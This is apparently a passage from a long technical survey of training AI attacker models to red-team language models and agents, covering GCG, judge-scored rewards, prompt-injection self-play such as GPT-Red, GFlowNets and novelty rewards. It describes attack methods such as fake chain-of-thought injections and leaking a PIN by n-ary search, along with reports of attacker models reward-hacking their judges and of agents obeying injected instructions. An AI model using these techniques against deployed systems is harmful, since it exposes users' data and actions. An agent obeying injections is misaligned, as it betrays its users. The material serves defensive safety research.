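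Li and colleagues then tried to make the target write 574 harmful sentences word for word. The investigator wrote 25 prompts per sentence and used the one for which the target gave the sentence the highest probability. The exact-match success rate was 2.6% after the first stage and 98.8% after DPO. Later rounds stayed above 95% and had higher entropy. But the published examples from every round include the harmful sentence in the prompt and tell the target to repeat it, so the user gains little from the output. The diversity penalty seems to have produced new phrasings of one strategy in this experiment.

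For 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, y* was again an opening that agrees to the request, and the researchers added a judge to the reward to reduce reward hacking. The success rate, measured with a GPT-4-based evaluator, rose from 42% after the first stage to between 98% and 100% after DPO. Li and colleagues note that this evaluator produces some false positives.

The same attacks succeeded on 98% of the requests against the larger Llama-3.3 70B, 28% against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first-stage data came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that may include jailbreaks written by people. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a synthetic dataset, the attacks still worked on every request against the original target, but success fell to 0% against Claude and to between 0% and 8% against GPT-4o, depending on where they placed the attack. Much of the transfer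 to other companies' models may therefore have come from human-written jailbreaks in the data rather than from the likelihood reward.

The method can also handle goals that have no exact wording. One investigator first writes a reply that satisfies a judge, and a second looks for a prompt that makes this reply probable. On a test with ordinary chat data, this raised the judge's average log-probability from −1.13 to −0.70, slightly better than the prompts that had originally produced the replies. Training on the judge's score alone did not improve it. This is good evidence that a concrete y* can be easier to learn from than a judge's score, even if a judge has to help choose y*.

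The later training stages improved the final results less on such goals. When the goal was to get the target to endorse common misconceptions, the success rate within 25 attempts rose from 81.7% after the first stage to 85.2% after all three. For signs of personality disorders, it rose from 75.5% to 80.7%. The judge was the same model as the target, and Li and colleagues report some reward hacking against their judges.

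### Problems with a fixed output

An opening that agrees to the request is short and easy to write for any request, but a model can produce it without going on to say anything harmful. Geisler and colleagues give an example in which GCG found a suffix that made Gemma 1.1 7B begin with the chosen opening more than 60% of the time, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly.

Using a full harmful answer as y* would avoid this, but the reward would then depend on the exact wording, and the target could give the same instructions in many other ways. Suppose one attack makes the target write y* 60% of the time and give a harmless reply otherwise, while another obtains a harmful answer 90% of the time but produces y* only 1% of the time. The first attack gets a reward of −0.51 and the second gets −4.61, even though the second obtains harmful answers more often. The problem grows with the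 length of y*. If the target gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.5, the reward is −69, and small differences in phrasing can outweigh the difference between compliance and refusal.

Rewarding exact wording is appropriate if the text itself is the secret, such as a password that the target must not reveal. But the attackers in *Atoxia* and the investigator project receive y* as input. An attacker that knows the password can put it in the prompt and earn a high reward when the target repeats it, even though nothing has leaked. The red team would have to withhold the password from the attacker or reject prompts that contain it.

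This method also requires the target's probabilities for text that the red team supplies. A developer can get these for its own model, but a chat service that returns only replies does not provide them. Researchers usually train against an open model instead and hope the attacks transfer, with the mixed results described above. For models that reason before they answer, the probability of y* straight after the prompt can be very different from its probability after the model has reasoned about the request. Computing the latter exactly would require summing over every possible line of reasoning.

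### Scoring sampled answers instead

To remove the dependence on one text, Geisler and colleagues let the target write its own answers and have a judge score them. They look for the prompt x that maximises the expected score:

E[R(y, x)], with y sampled from p(y | x)

If the judge's score is an accurate probability that an answer is harmful, this equals the probability that the prompt produces a harmful answer. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, provides the gradient:

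∇E[R] = E[R(y, x) · ∇ log p(y | x)]

The method still uses log-probability, but now for several answers, each weighted by its score. To reduce noise, it subtracts the average score of the other answers from each score. For example, if three answers score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, their weights are +0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, so the search makes the first answer more probable and the other two less probable. The older objective is the special case with a single answer, the agreeing opening, whose score is always 1.

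Geisler and colleagues used this to improve individual prompts and did not train an attacker. They tested GCG with both objectives on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and used HarmBench's judge to measure success. The success rate rose from 35% to 73% against Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% against Llama 2 7B, and from 63% to 87% against Gemma 1.1 7B.

Adding a random answer to the agreeing opening barely changed the result against Llama 3. But the rate rose to 56% when the search also kept the most probable harmful answer found so far, and to 73% when it added the target's most likely reply. In effect, the search replaces a guessed y* with one the target has generated.

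They also attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. GCG succeeded on 2% of the requests with the fixed opening and 23% with the new objective. On requests where the new objective had already beaten the undefended model, GCG succeeded 50% of the time when the search started from that model's harmful answers instead of the agreeing opening. Testing with a fixed output can therefore make a target look much safer than it is, especially if its developers have defended it against that kind of opening.

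But this method again needs a judge and so has the problems that come with one. The HarmBench judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so they gave little guidance while every answer was harmless. Geisler and colleagues partly made up for this by also scoring the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each answer, in case a harmful passage appeared early.

In the GCG experiments, the same judge guided the search and measured its success, so some of the improvement could come from exploiting that judge. Geisler and colleagues also ran experiments with a different search algorithm, guided by a smaller judge based on another model, and kept the original judge for the final scores. The success rate still rose from 57% to 69% against Llama 3 and from 54% to 84% against Gemma 1.1 7B, though only from 17% to 22% against Llama 2. These gains make it less likely that exploiting the judge is the whole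 explanation.

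## Rewards from checking what the target did

Geisler and colleagues needed a judge because whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning. Other failures are events that the computer running the agent can log, such as deleting a file, sending a password to an outside address or crashing a program. A script can then calculate the reward from the log without interpreting any text.

### Tasks that supply their own check

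Suppose the target's system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, includes the PIN 4821 and an instruction not to reveal it. The attacker writes the user's message, the target replies, and a program searches the reply for those four digits. The attacker receives a reward of 1 if the program finds them and 0 otherwise. The instruction to keep the PIN secret already defines the failure, so the check needs one line of code and no labelled examples. The red team can create as many new tasks as it wants by changing the number. It must not give the attacker the PIN, for the same reason as with the password in the previous section.

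OpenAI trained GPT-Red partly on tasks like this. Other tasks required the target to replace text according to a fixed pattern or sort a text into set fields, which a program can check just as easily.

Such a check covers only the leaks its author thought of. A target that spelled out the digits as words would pass. In one of OpenAI's published examples, GPT-Red identified a secret PIN by n-ary search, which repeatedly divides the possible numbers into groups and finds out which group contains the right one. Repeatedly halving the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs finds the right one in at most 14 yes-or-no questions, and a check that looks for the four digits would flag none of the answers.

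For an agent, the program can check the record of tool calls instead of the reply. If the goal is to make the agent post an API key (a password for a piece of software) to a particular web address, the program looks for a request to that address containing the key. Beutel and colleagues had a language model write criteria for each goal because no single grader could cover the variety of goals in prompt injection. Checking tool calls also requires a separate check for each goal, but each check is written in code.

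With a yes-or-no reward, GRPO learns nothing while every attack fails. *ContextLeak* (2026) describes a more gradual reward. The attacker writes the name and description of a malicious tool to make an agent select the tool and pass private information to it. The reward depends on whether the agent selects the tool and, if it does, on how closely the information it passes matches the context the attacker is trying to extract. An attack that leaks part of the context scores higher than one that leaks nothing.

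Some actions, such as sending an email, are failures if an injected instruction caused them but not if the user asked for them. *CoDeL* (2026) therefore compares each run with a clean run of the same task, without the injection, and a judge ignores any action that appears in both. The judge is instructed to go by what the agent did, so an agent that complains about the injection and then obeys it still counts as compromised. The method still needs a judge, but the clean run leaves the judge less to decide.

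### How GPT-Red turns ordinary tasks into attacks

An event check is useful only in an environment where the event can happen, and building thousands of such environments by hand would be slow. For GPT-Red, OpenAI converted tasks it already used to train its agents, such as searching the web, reading email, calling functions and editing code. These tasks already included a way to check whether the agent had done its job, so OpenAI only had to add a place for the attack, a goal for the attacker and a check for that goal.

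One round of training works as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place to insert the attack and a goal, such as making the agent delete a directory.
2. The attacker sees limited information about the task, usually the user's latest message and the original text at the insertion point. It drafts attacks and tries them on the defender.
3. The attacker submits a final version, and the system discards the trial runs.
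4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack receives 0.
5. The system inserts a valid attack and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. Further checks establish whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

Because the reward comes from a new run of the submitted attack, it favours reliable attacks over ones that succeeded once by luck. An attack that works 10% of the time will probably succeed at least once in 20 trials, but submitting it earns the reward only 10% of the time.

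The trials also give the attacker much more information than the final reward does. The attacker sometimes sees everything the defender did after reading the attack, often with the probabilities of the defender's tokens, and it can receive comments from judge models. GPT-Red therefore uses judges and token probabilities even where a program calculates the reward. In a test with an untrained attacker, refining one attack over successive queries succeeded more often than using the same number of queries for independent attempts.

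### What the attacker may change

OpenAI lets the attacker modify a single tool response or a few unimportant files. The modified text could be the body of an email, part of a web page or a downloaded market report. The attacker is not allowed to edit the file that holds a user's standing instructions for a coding agent, because the agent is supposed to obey that file. Without this limit, the attacker could win by rewriting the user's instructions, and the defender would lose for obeying them as it should.

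Some tasks add restrictions, for example on the attack's length or format. If a search tool always returns results with certain fields, the attack may have to keep those fields. Programs and language models enforce the rules. OpenAI says it assessed these checks qualitatively and found them highly effective, but gives no error rate.

Giving invalid attacks a reward of 0 removes the incentive to cheat. If a valid attack that fails also earns 0, as a simple yes-or-no reward would imply, an invalid attack earns the same as a failed valid one and never more. A validity checker that missed some violations would restore the incentive, since attacks that break the rules would probably succeed more often than valid ones.

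GPT-Red can also produce attacks as images, such as an advertisement on a web page or a scanned document. If its image replaces one that the defender needs, the new image must keep the facts required to answer the user. Otherwise the defender could fail its task because the attacker had removed the answer.

### Separate rewards for attacker and defender

In the PIN task, one check can reward both the attacker and the defender. OpenAI often made those rewards symmetrical, so one model gained what the other lost. An agent with a real task to do needs two checks, one for whether it ignored the attack and one for whether it completed the task. A defender that stopped work whenever it read an email would pass the first check without completing its task.

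OpenAI doesn't publish the values of its rewards, but a later academic system does. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained an attacker and a defender on agent tasks in seven domains. One program checks whether the attack succeeded and another whether the agent completed the task. The attacker receives 1 for a successful attack, 0.05 for a failed one in the correct format and 0 for a malformed one. The defender receives:

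- 1 for completing the task without being compromised;
- −0.2 for avoiding the attack but failing the task;
- −1 if the attack succeeds, whether or not it completes the task.

These numbers determine how cautious the defender should be. Suppose it can either do nothing and receive −0.2, or attempt a task that it will complete unless the attack succeeds. If the attack succeeds with probability c, attempting the task is worth (1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c on average. That exceeds −0.2 as long as c is below 0.6, so the defender should sometimes attempt the task even when the attack is more likely to succeed than fail. A larger penalty for compromise would lower this threshold.

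Checking only whether the agent completed the task would miss many successful attacks. Before training, Zhang and colleagues' agent completed 61.1% of tasks under attack, but only 39.6% without being compromised. In the remaining 21.5% of tasks, it did what both the user and the attacker wanted, for example by completing a purchase but leaking the passcode used to confirm it. A user who saw only the finished purchase would have no reason to suspect the leak.

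The attacker may succeed too rarely at first to learn from its successes. Zhang and colleagues therefore had two larger models write attacks, kept those that the program confirmed as successful, and trained the attacker to imitate them before reinforcement learning began.

### Why several defenders train at once

When OpenAI ran self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This makes sense, since one reliable attack earns the full reward every time until the defender learns to resist it. With nine defenders that have different weaknesses, an attack that works on only three would succeed a third of the time. An attacker that first tests the defender to find its weakness can do better.

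OpenAI tested this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders and then trying the attacks found for each one on the other eight. Some attacks did not transfer, which indicates that the attacker had adapted to its opponents. This result is weaker evidence that the attacks on any one opponent were varied. OpenAI bases that claim on reading GPT-Red's attacks, which it found highly diverse even within the same environment, but it reports no measurement of their diversity.

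It's also unclear how much of the final training run was strictly self-play. OpenAI describes GPT-Red as training alongside defenders that learn at the same time, as in Self-RedTeam and TriPlay-RL, but for the final run it mentions only past models, up to GPT-5.5, as opponents. The evidence that opponents that learn are helpful comes from smaller experiments, in which the defender had to follow a system message despite conflicting messages from the attacker.

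In those experiments, OpenAI trained defenders against three attackers. One was a frozen model that wrote a single attack, another was a frozen model that could test its attacks on the defender first, and the third learned through self-play. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. That attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a type of attack and rose again when the attacker found another.

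OpenAI also checked whether the attacker forgot old attacks as it learned new ones. It tested saved copies of the attacker against saved copies of the defender from different points in training. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones, including against old defenders. OpenAI gives no figures for its finding that attackers trained alone did worse against unfamiliar defenders.

Zhang and colleagues provide some numbers on a related idea, which is to keep past versions of both players as opponents. The agent was a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, and programs scored 1,187 tasks under attack by an attacker that adapted its later injections to the agent's behaviour:

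| Defender | ASR | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Trained with the latest attacker only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Trained with past opponents as well | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then trained on demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Past opponents helped the defender a little and seem to have helped the attacker too. The attacker's success rate against the untrained agent was about 66% with past opponents and 58% without them, though each version was run only once.

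The large improvement came in the last step. The trained attackers attacked two stronger models, programs selected the runs in which those models completed the task safely, and the defender learned to imitate those runs. Most of the fall from 41.3% to 0.2% is therefore due to imitation rather than to the contest. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the contest made the imitation more effective by preparing the defender and supplying attacks.

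### GPT-Red against people and untrained models

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attacks.

Much of this gap may come from being able to test attacks on the defender. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had no access to the defender and much better when it did, and GPT-Red did better still. Comparing GPT-Red with the GPT-5.5 that had access is therefore the fairest measure of what training added. OpenAI cautions that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not.

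A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios, with three runs per attacker. They progressed similarly on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red continued to find attacks.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red against an agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. The prices and orders show whether the attacks worked, so nobody needs to interpret the agent's messages to score the test. This is a single case, but it shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a system in use.

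### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. It reports these results for the finished model:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | ASR below 4% |
| Strong GPT-Red attacks, datasets and domains held out of training | Resisted more than 50% in every group, and 89% in the best |
| Human attacks from the competition | Resisted all, after correction of one grading error |
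| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | Failed on 0.05% |

A fake chain-of-thought attack imitates the target's private reasoning so that the target treats an injected instruction as its own conclusion. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this attack, though other researchers found it independently. In direct prompt injection, the attack is in a message to the model instead of in material the model reads while working.

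The percentages differ so much because the tests differ in difficulty. For one of the held-out sets, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded the entire coding-agent domain from this training. Resisting a little over half of the attacks in the hardest group is a real improvement, but many of them still succeed.

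The test that produced the result below 4% favored the attacker in some respects. GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 before submitting them, and GPT-5.6 ran without the additional safeguards it has in a product. OpenAI says this makes the ASR higher than a real attacker would achieve. But the test held out only the scenarios. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed.

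The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the remaining failure rate at about 3.8% per attempt and points out that even a low rate can mean frequent failures. If each attempt independently had a 3.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 98% chance in 100. The real figures are probably lower, because the failures are likely to cluster in the easier scenarios.

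OpenAI made all of these measurements itself and keeps GPT-Red internal, so outsiders can't repeat them. It acknowledges that errors in labels and rewards affect all its tests. It also reports no results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways, so we can't credit GPT-Red with the whole gain from 5.2% to 95.9%, although it is hard to see what else would have improved resistance to this one type of attack so much. OpenAI found no loss of general capability and no sign that the model had become safer just by refusing legitimate requests.

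The trend continues in safety tests of two newer models, which OpenAI published in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* on 7 October 2026. Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) reports in a Chinese news article on the release, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, that Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, while Luna resisted 99.79% and 95.80%. These tests also used GPT-Red, so they share the limitation that the attacker helped both to train the models and to test them.

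### Where program checks run out

A program can establish that an event happened without showing that the attack exposed a weakness worth fixing. In one of OpenAI's examples, the system message requires valid JSON, and the attacker asks for an object with at least 50 nested levels. The target mismatches the brackets, and the check records a violation. The target broke the rule because the request was too hard for it, not because the attacker persuaded it to disobey.

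Harmful advice is a more basic problem because there is no event to check. Whether instructions would help somebody make a weapon depends on their content, and any harm happens later and elsewhere. When the attacker's goal is to elicit such advice, OpenAI scores the defender's answer with rubrics that measure how close it comes to a maximally harmful one. The attacker tries to raise the score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer.

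Two filters limit how an attacker can exploit the rubric. One rejects attacks that already contain the disallowed content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The answer might score as very harmful, but the user would learn nothing new from it. This filter would have rejected the attacks from Li and colleagues' investigators, which made the target repeat harmful sentences already in the prompt.

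The other filter rejects attacks that do not look like plausible conversations with a user. This should make the attacks more relevant to ordinary use, but it also excludes some that work, such as the gibberish suffixes that GCG finds. A determined attacker could still send these suffixes, and a red-teaming model trained with this filter may not explore them.

The rubrics and both filters depend on judgements about meaning, so this part of GPT-Red has the same weaknesses as the methods in the earlier sections. OpenAI reports no accuracy figures for the rubrics or the filters. It says GPT-Red has had less training on harmful advice than on prompt injection, and the GPT-5.6 results above are all about prompt injection.

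### Crashes as a reward for attackers and reviewers

In software security, an automated check can settle questions that seem to need an expert. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets AI agents against each other over changes to widely used open-source libraries. One agent hides a memory error in a change and writes a small program that triggers it. Another reviews the change without seeing that program and can approve the code or repair it.

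A grader then runs the triggering program on three versions of the library. The attacker wins only if the original code does not crash, the attacked code crashes, and the code still crashes after review. Like the clean run in *CoDeL*, the run on the original code excludes crashes that the attack did not cause. Three reviewers stopped between 85% and 91% of 1,088 valid attacks.

These results show why the event is a better basis for a reward than the reviewer's verdict. GPT-6-Sol, one of the reviewers, missed 100 attacks. In 79 of them, it rejected the change but repaired the wrong part of the code, so the crash still occurred. An evaluator that read only the verdict would have counted those 79 as successes for the reviewer.

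The attacker writes part of the code that the grader runs, so it could try to fake a crash. The grader therefore requires both a fatal signal from the operating system and an error report that locates the fault inside the library. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that code could still pass by printing a convincing report and then really crashing for another reason.

Repaired code can also pass the check without working, because a reviewer could stop the crash by deleting the feature that contained the error. This was probably uncommon, since the reviewers' reports identified the location of the hidden error in 92% to 93% of the attacks they stopped. But those reviewers had not trained on this reward, and reinforcement learning would make deletion more likely if it earned reward.

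Yang and colleagues propose using the crash result to train both the attacker and the reviewer. The attacker would be rewarded if the crash still occurred after review, and the reviewer would be rewarded for preventing it without breaking the build, disabling the error reports or undoing the whole change. They would include harmless changes so that the reviewer could not win by deleting code indiscriminately. They did not run this training, so *CyberDual* provides evidence about the check but not about what a model would learn from it.

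Their results suggest where the attacker would find a signal. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, attackers won about 2% of the time when they worked on a single assigned task, and about 21% when they could spread the error over a series of real changes. With eight attempts per group and a yes-or-no reward, about 85% of groups would provide no signal in the first setting, compared with about 15% in the second.

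## Rewards for novelty and the problem of repeated attacks

An attacker model trained only on success gets no extra reward for finding a second attack once it has a reliable first one, no matter where the reward comes from. Red teaming needs a variety of attacks, because developers can only fix the weaknesses it finds. Researchers have therefore added rewards for novelty, which a program can calculate by comparing texts, without judging whether any of them did harm.

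### How one attack takes over

If only one of eight attacks for a goal succeeds, and it presents the request as a hypothetical question, GRPO makes hypothetical questions more common in the next group, and more common still if they succeed there too. This leads to mode collapse, in which the attacker soon stops trying other approaches that might work just as well, and so never receives any reward for them.

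The KL penalty should prevent this, but researchers often give it little weight. As in the derivation of ReGap, the best possible attacker writes each prompt with a probability proportional to π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is now the prompt's average reward. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) used β = 0.001. At that value, raising a prompt's average reward from 0.90 to 0.91 makes the prompt about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable. Like Perez and colleagues before them, they found that a stronger penalty preserved more variety but made the attacks less effective.

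Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the point in training where variety disappears. In each iteration, a 14-billion-parameter attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and HarmBench's classifier gave each a reward of 1 or 0. The defender stayed frozen in one run and trained in the other two, one of which halved the attacker's learning rate. Tava measured diversity as the average distance between embeddings of attacks on the same request, relative to the untrained attacker:

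| | Frozen defender | Training defender | Training defender, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained after 12 iterations | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Diversity retained after 24 iterations | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Attacks with the most common opening, iterations 21–24 | 80–92% | 83–88% | 62–77% |
| Success of that opening / of other attacks, iterations 19–24 | 60% / 47% | 62% / 52% | 33% / 23% |

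An opening here means an attack's first four words. GRPO suppressed the alternatives to the dominant opening even though they worked nearly as well. In the middle column, if 85% of a group's attacks use the dominant opening, the group's average success rate is 60.5%. The other attacks then have an average advantage of about −0.17, so training makes them rarer even though they succeed more than half the time. Tava recorded similar advantages, between −0.12 and −0.18, from iteration 17 to 21.

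In Tava's experiment, training the defender delayed the narrowing of attacks but did not prevent it. The self-play results of Liu and colleagues seem to conflict with this, since no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks. But each of Tava's defender updates lasted only about 12 optimisation steps, and over half of the attacks still beat the defender at the end, so the familiar attack kept earning reward. Tava also ran each version only once.

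### A reward that falls with repetition

Hong and colleagues borrowed their remedy from research on curiosity in reinforcement learning, where a program earns extra reward for exploring what it has not seen before. Their attacker maximises

E[R(y) − λ_E log π(x) + λ_W B_wording(x) + λ_M B_meaning(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

R(y) is the success reward. The second term is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness because it is larger for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write. B_wording is minus the Self-BLEU score, which measures the overlap in short word sequences between the new prompt and all prompts written earlier in training. B_meaning is minus the cosine similarity between the new prompt's embedding and those of the earlier prompts. The two novelty terms each have a weight of 1, and the entropy bonus has a weight of 0.01.

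A simplified example, with invented numbers and only the meaning term, shows how a repeated success loses value. Suppose the attacker has written nine prompts and then finds attack A, which has a success reward of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.1 to those nine. Each copy of A has a similarity of 1 to the earlier copies:

| Copies of A already written | Average similarity to earlier prompts | Total reward for writing A again |
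|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

A different attack with a success reward of only 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1 to all earlier attacks gets a total reward of 0.50. Once the attacker has written A five times, this weaker but newer attack gets a higher total reward than repeating A.

The attacker was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, and a hate-speech classifier supplied R(y). Hong and colleagues tested their method against Dolly-v2-7B, a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They obtained more toxic replies than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and from more varied prompts. The entropy bonus alone helped much less, because it doesn't take earlier prompts into account and an attacker can earn it by choosing at random among a few old attacks.

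The novelty terms need careful weighting. Hong and colleagues warn that these terms can dominate training. In one run by Padmakumar and colleagues, a diversity reward preceded a complete collapse. Beutel and colleagues reduced this risk by multiplying their style reward by the success reward instead of adding it.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another approach is to change what the attacker is trying to do. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, applied this to attackers, with the reward

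R(x) = exp((1/β) · E[log p(harmful | x, y)]) · π₀(x)^(1/γ)

The first factor depends on a classifier's confidence that the target's replies are harmful, and the second on how natural the prompt is. The constants β and γ set how sharply each factor separates good prompts from bad ones. Training minimises

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

where Z is a learned estimate of the total reward over all possible prompts. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then π(x) = R(x)/Z.

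Suppose only three attacks exist, with rewards of 4, 4 and 2. The GFlowNet should write them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. An ordinary reinforcement learner earns the same average reward from any mixture of the first two, and often ends up writing just one. If the GFlowNet wrote the first attack 90% of the time, and Z equaled the total reward of 10, log Z + log π(x) would be log 9. This exceeds log 4, the log of the attack's reward, so training would make the attack less probable even though it works.

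A prompt's probability is proportional to its reward, which depends on β and the prompt's naturalness as well as the classifier's score. With β = 1, a prompt whose replies score 0.9 is 1.8 times as probable as an equally natural one whose replies score 0.5. With β = 0.1, it is 1.8¹⁰, or about 360, times as probable. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) points out that the best attacker under the usual KL formula has much the same form. The GFlowNet's advantage must therefore come largely from how it trains. It can learn from stored earlier attacks as well as new ones, which makes it less likely to forget a kind of attack it has stopped writing.

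Lee and colleagues found β hard to set, so they added a second stage. They collected the prompts that scored well on both harm and naturalness during training, went back to the original model and fine-tuned it to imitate them all equally. The table shows how often attacks worked, according to Llama Guard, for GPT-2 attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it:

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
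|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted with five examples | 18.3% | 8.1% | 20.3% | 25.5% |
| Reinforcement learning for success | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet with second stage | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

The 98.5% comes from almost identical prompts, which failed completely on the Llama models, so it is much less useful than it looks. But the table also shows that the GFlowNet alone did worse than simple prompting on its own target. It mainly contributed a varied collection of working attacks for the second stage to learn from. Lee and colleagues tried to build such a collection with the novelty-rewarded attacker, this time against Llama-2-7b-chat, but it never found an attack that worked.

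### Making old attacks stop working

Yun and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Lee's, noticed that GFlowNet attackers still kept to the weaknesses that were easiest to find. One attacker wrote request after request for somebody's home address in different words. Active Attacks, presented at ICML 2026, therefore changes the target during training:

1. An attacker trains against the target with the GFlowNet objective, and a program stores the prompts that succeed.
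2. The researchers instruct the target to refuse each stored prompt, and fine-tune it on those refusals so that it will refuse without the instruction.
3. They reset the attacker to its original weights, empty its store of past experience and start again against the repaired target.
4. After five rounds, they fine-tune a fresh attacker on the successful prompts from every round.

Attacks from earlier rounds now earn little reward, so the attacker has to find different ones. GPT-Red's use of several defenders also reduces the reward for a single attack, but its attacker carries its habits from one defender to the next. Resetting the attacker removes those habits. Tava's results suggest that this could matter, since repairing the defender gradually did not break them.

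Yun and colleagues safety-trained one copy of a target on prompts from a plain GFlowNet and another on prompts from Active Attacks. With Llama Guard 2 as evaluator, Active Attacks then succeeded against the first copy 31.28% of the time, while the plain GFlowNet succeeded against the second 0.07% of the time. They describe this as a relative gain of more than 400 times, which is misleading because the two percentages come from different attackers against different targets, and dividing by a number close to zero makes almost any difference look enormous. The 31% is impressive on its own, since it shows that the plain GFlowNet had left many weaknesses undiscovered.

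Active Attacks also produced better training data than the plain GFlowNet. Across four targets, safety training on its prompts raised the share of attacks resisted from 39.6% to 99.7%, compared with 91.0% for the plain GFlowNet's prompts. The test attacks came from all the methods compared, including Active Attacks. Nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, resisted at least 97% of attacks after training on prompts found with a 1.5-billion-parameter target. The extra fine-tuning took 1 hour 18 minutes, adding about 6% to the original 22 and a half hours.

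Yun and colleagues report no loss on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Those tests do not measure whether the target had begun to refuse harmless requests, which is a real possibility after fine-tuning only on refusals.

They also propose a different measure of diversity, because the prompts about home addresses had looked varied by cosine distance. Llama Guard 2 assigns each prompt to a category of harm, and the distance between two prompts is 0 if they share a category and 1 otherwise. If 80% of prompts concern privacy and 20% concern hate, the average distance between two randomly chosen prompts is 0.32. Active Attacks scored much higher than the other methods on this measure. But a red team would get no credit on it for finding a kind of failure that has no category yet.

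### Why novelty cannot replace an evaluator

Hong et al., Lee et al. and Yun et al. all used an existing classifier to decide which attacks worked. Novelty rewards only push the attacker towards unfamiliar text, most of which has no effect on the target. For example, the prompts that Lee et al.'s novelty-rewarded attacker wrote against Llama-2-7b-chat had an average cosine distance of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the GFlowNet with its second stage, but none of them worked.

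The earlier numerical example shows how this can happen. If the wording term is included, and an exact copy of an earlier prompt loses the maximum of 1, then a tenth copy of attack A scores 0.9 − 0.55 − 1 = −0.65. A new prompt that achieves nothing, with a similarity of 0.1 and a wording overlap of 0.2, scores −0.3, so the attacker does better with the useless prompt. In their experiments with instruction-following targets, Hong and colleagues had to add a penalty from another classifier that detects gibberish.

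A faulty success signal makes the problem harder to notice because the strange text appears to work. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, as judged by a toxicity classifier. In the published examples, the prompts are mostly odd or incoherent questions, such as how to tell whether a cat is a good friend. The target politely explains that the question makes no sense, as its system message instructed. A few replies are tactless, but hardly any would worry a developer.

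Sixteen people also spent five minutes each trying to provoke the same model, and none of their 100 prompts drew a reply that the classifier scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that automated attackers find failures that people overlook. The examples suggest another explanation, that the people were looking for toxic replies while the attacker had found replies that the classifier mislabelled. When Lee and colleagues used the same method against this model with Llama Guard as the classifier, no prompt scored above 0.2. This result is consistent with mislabelling, although the two set-ups differed in other ways.

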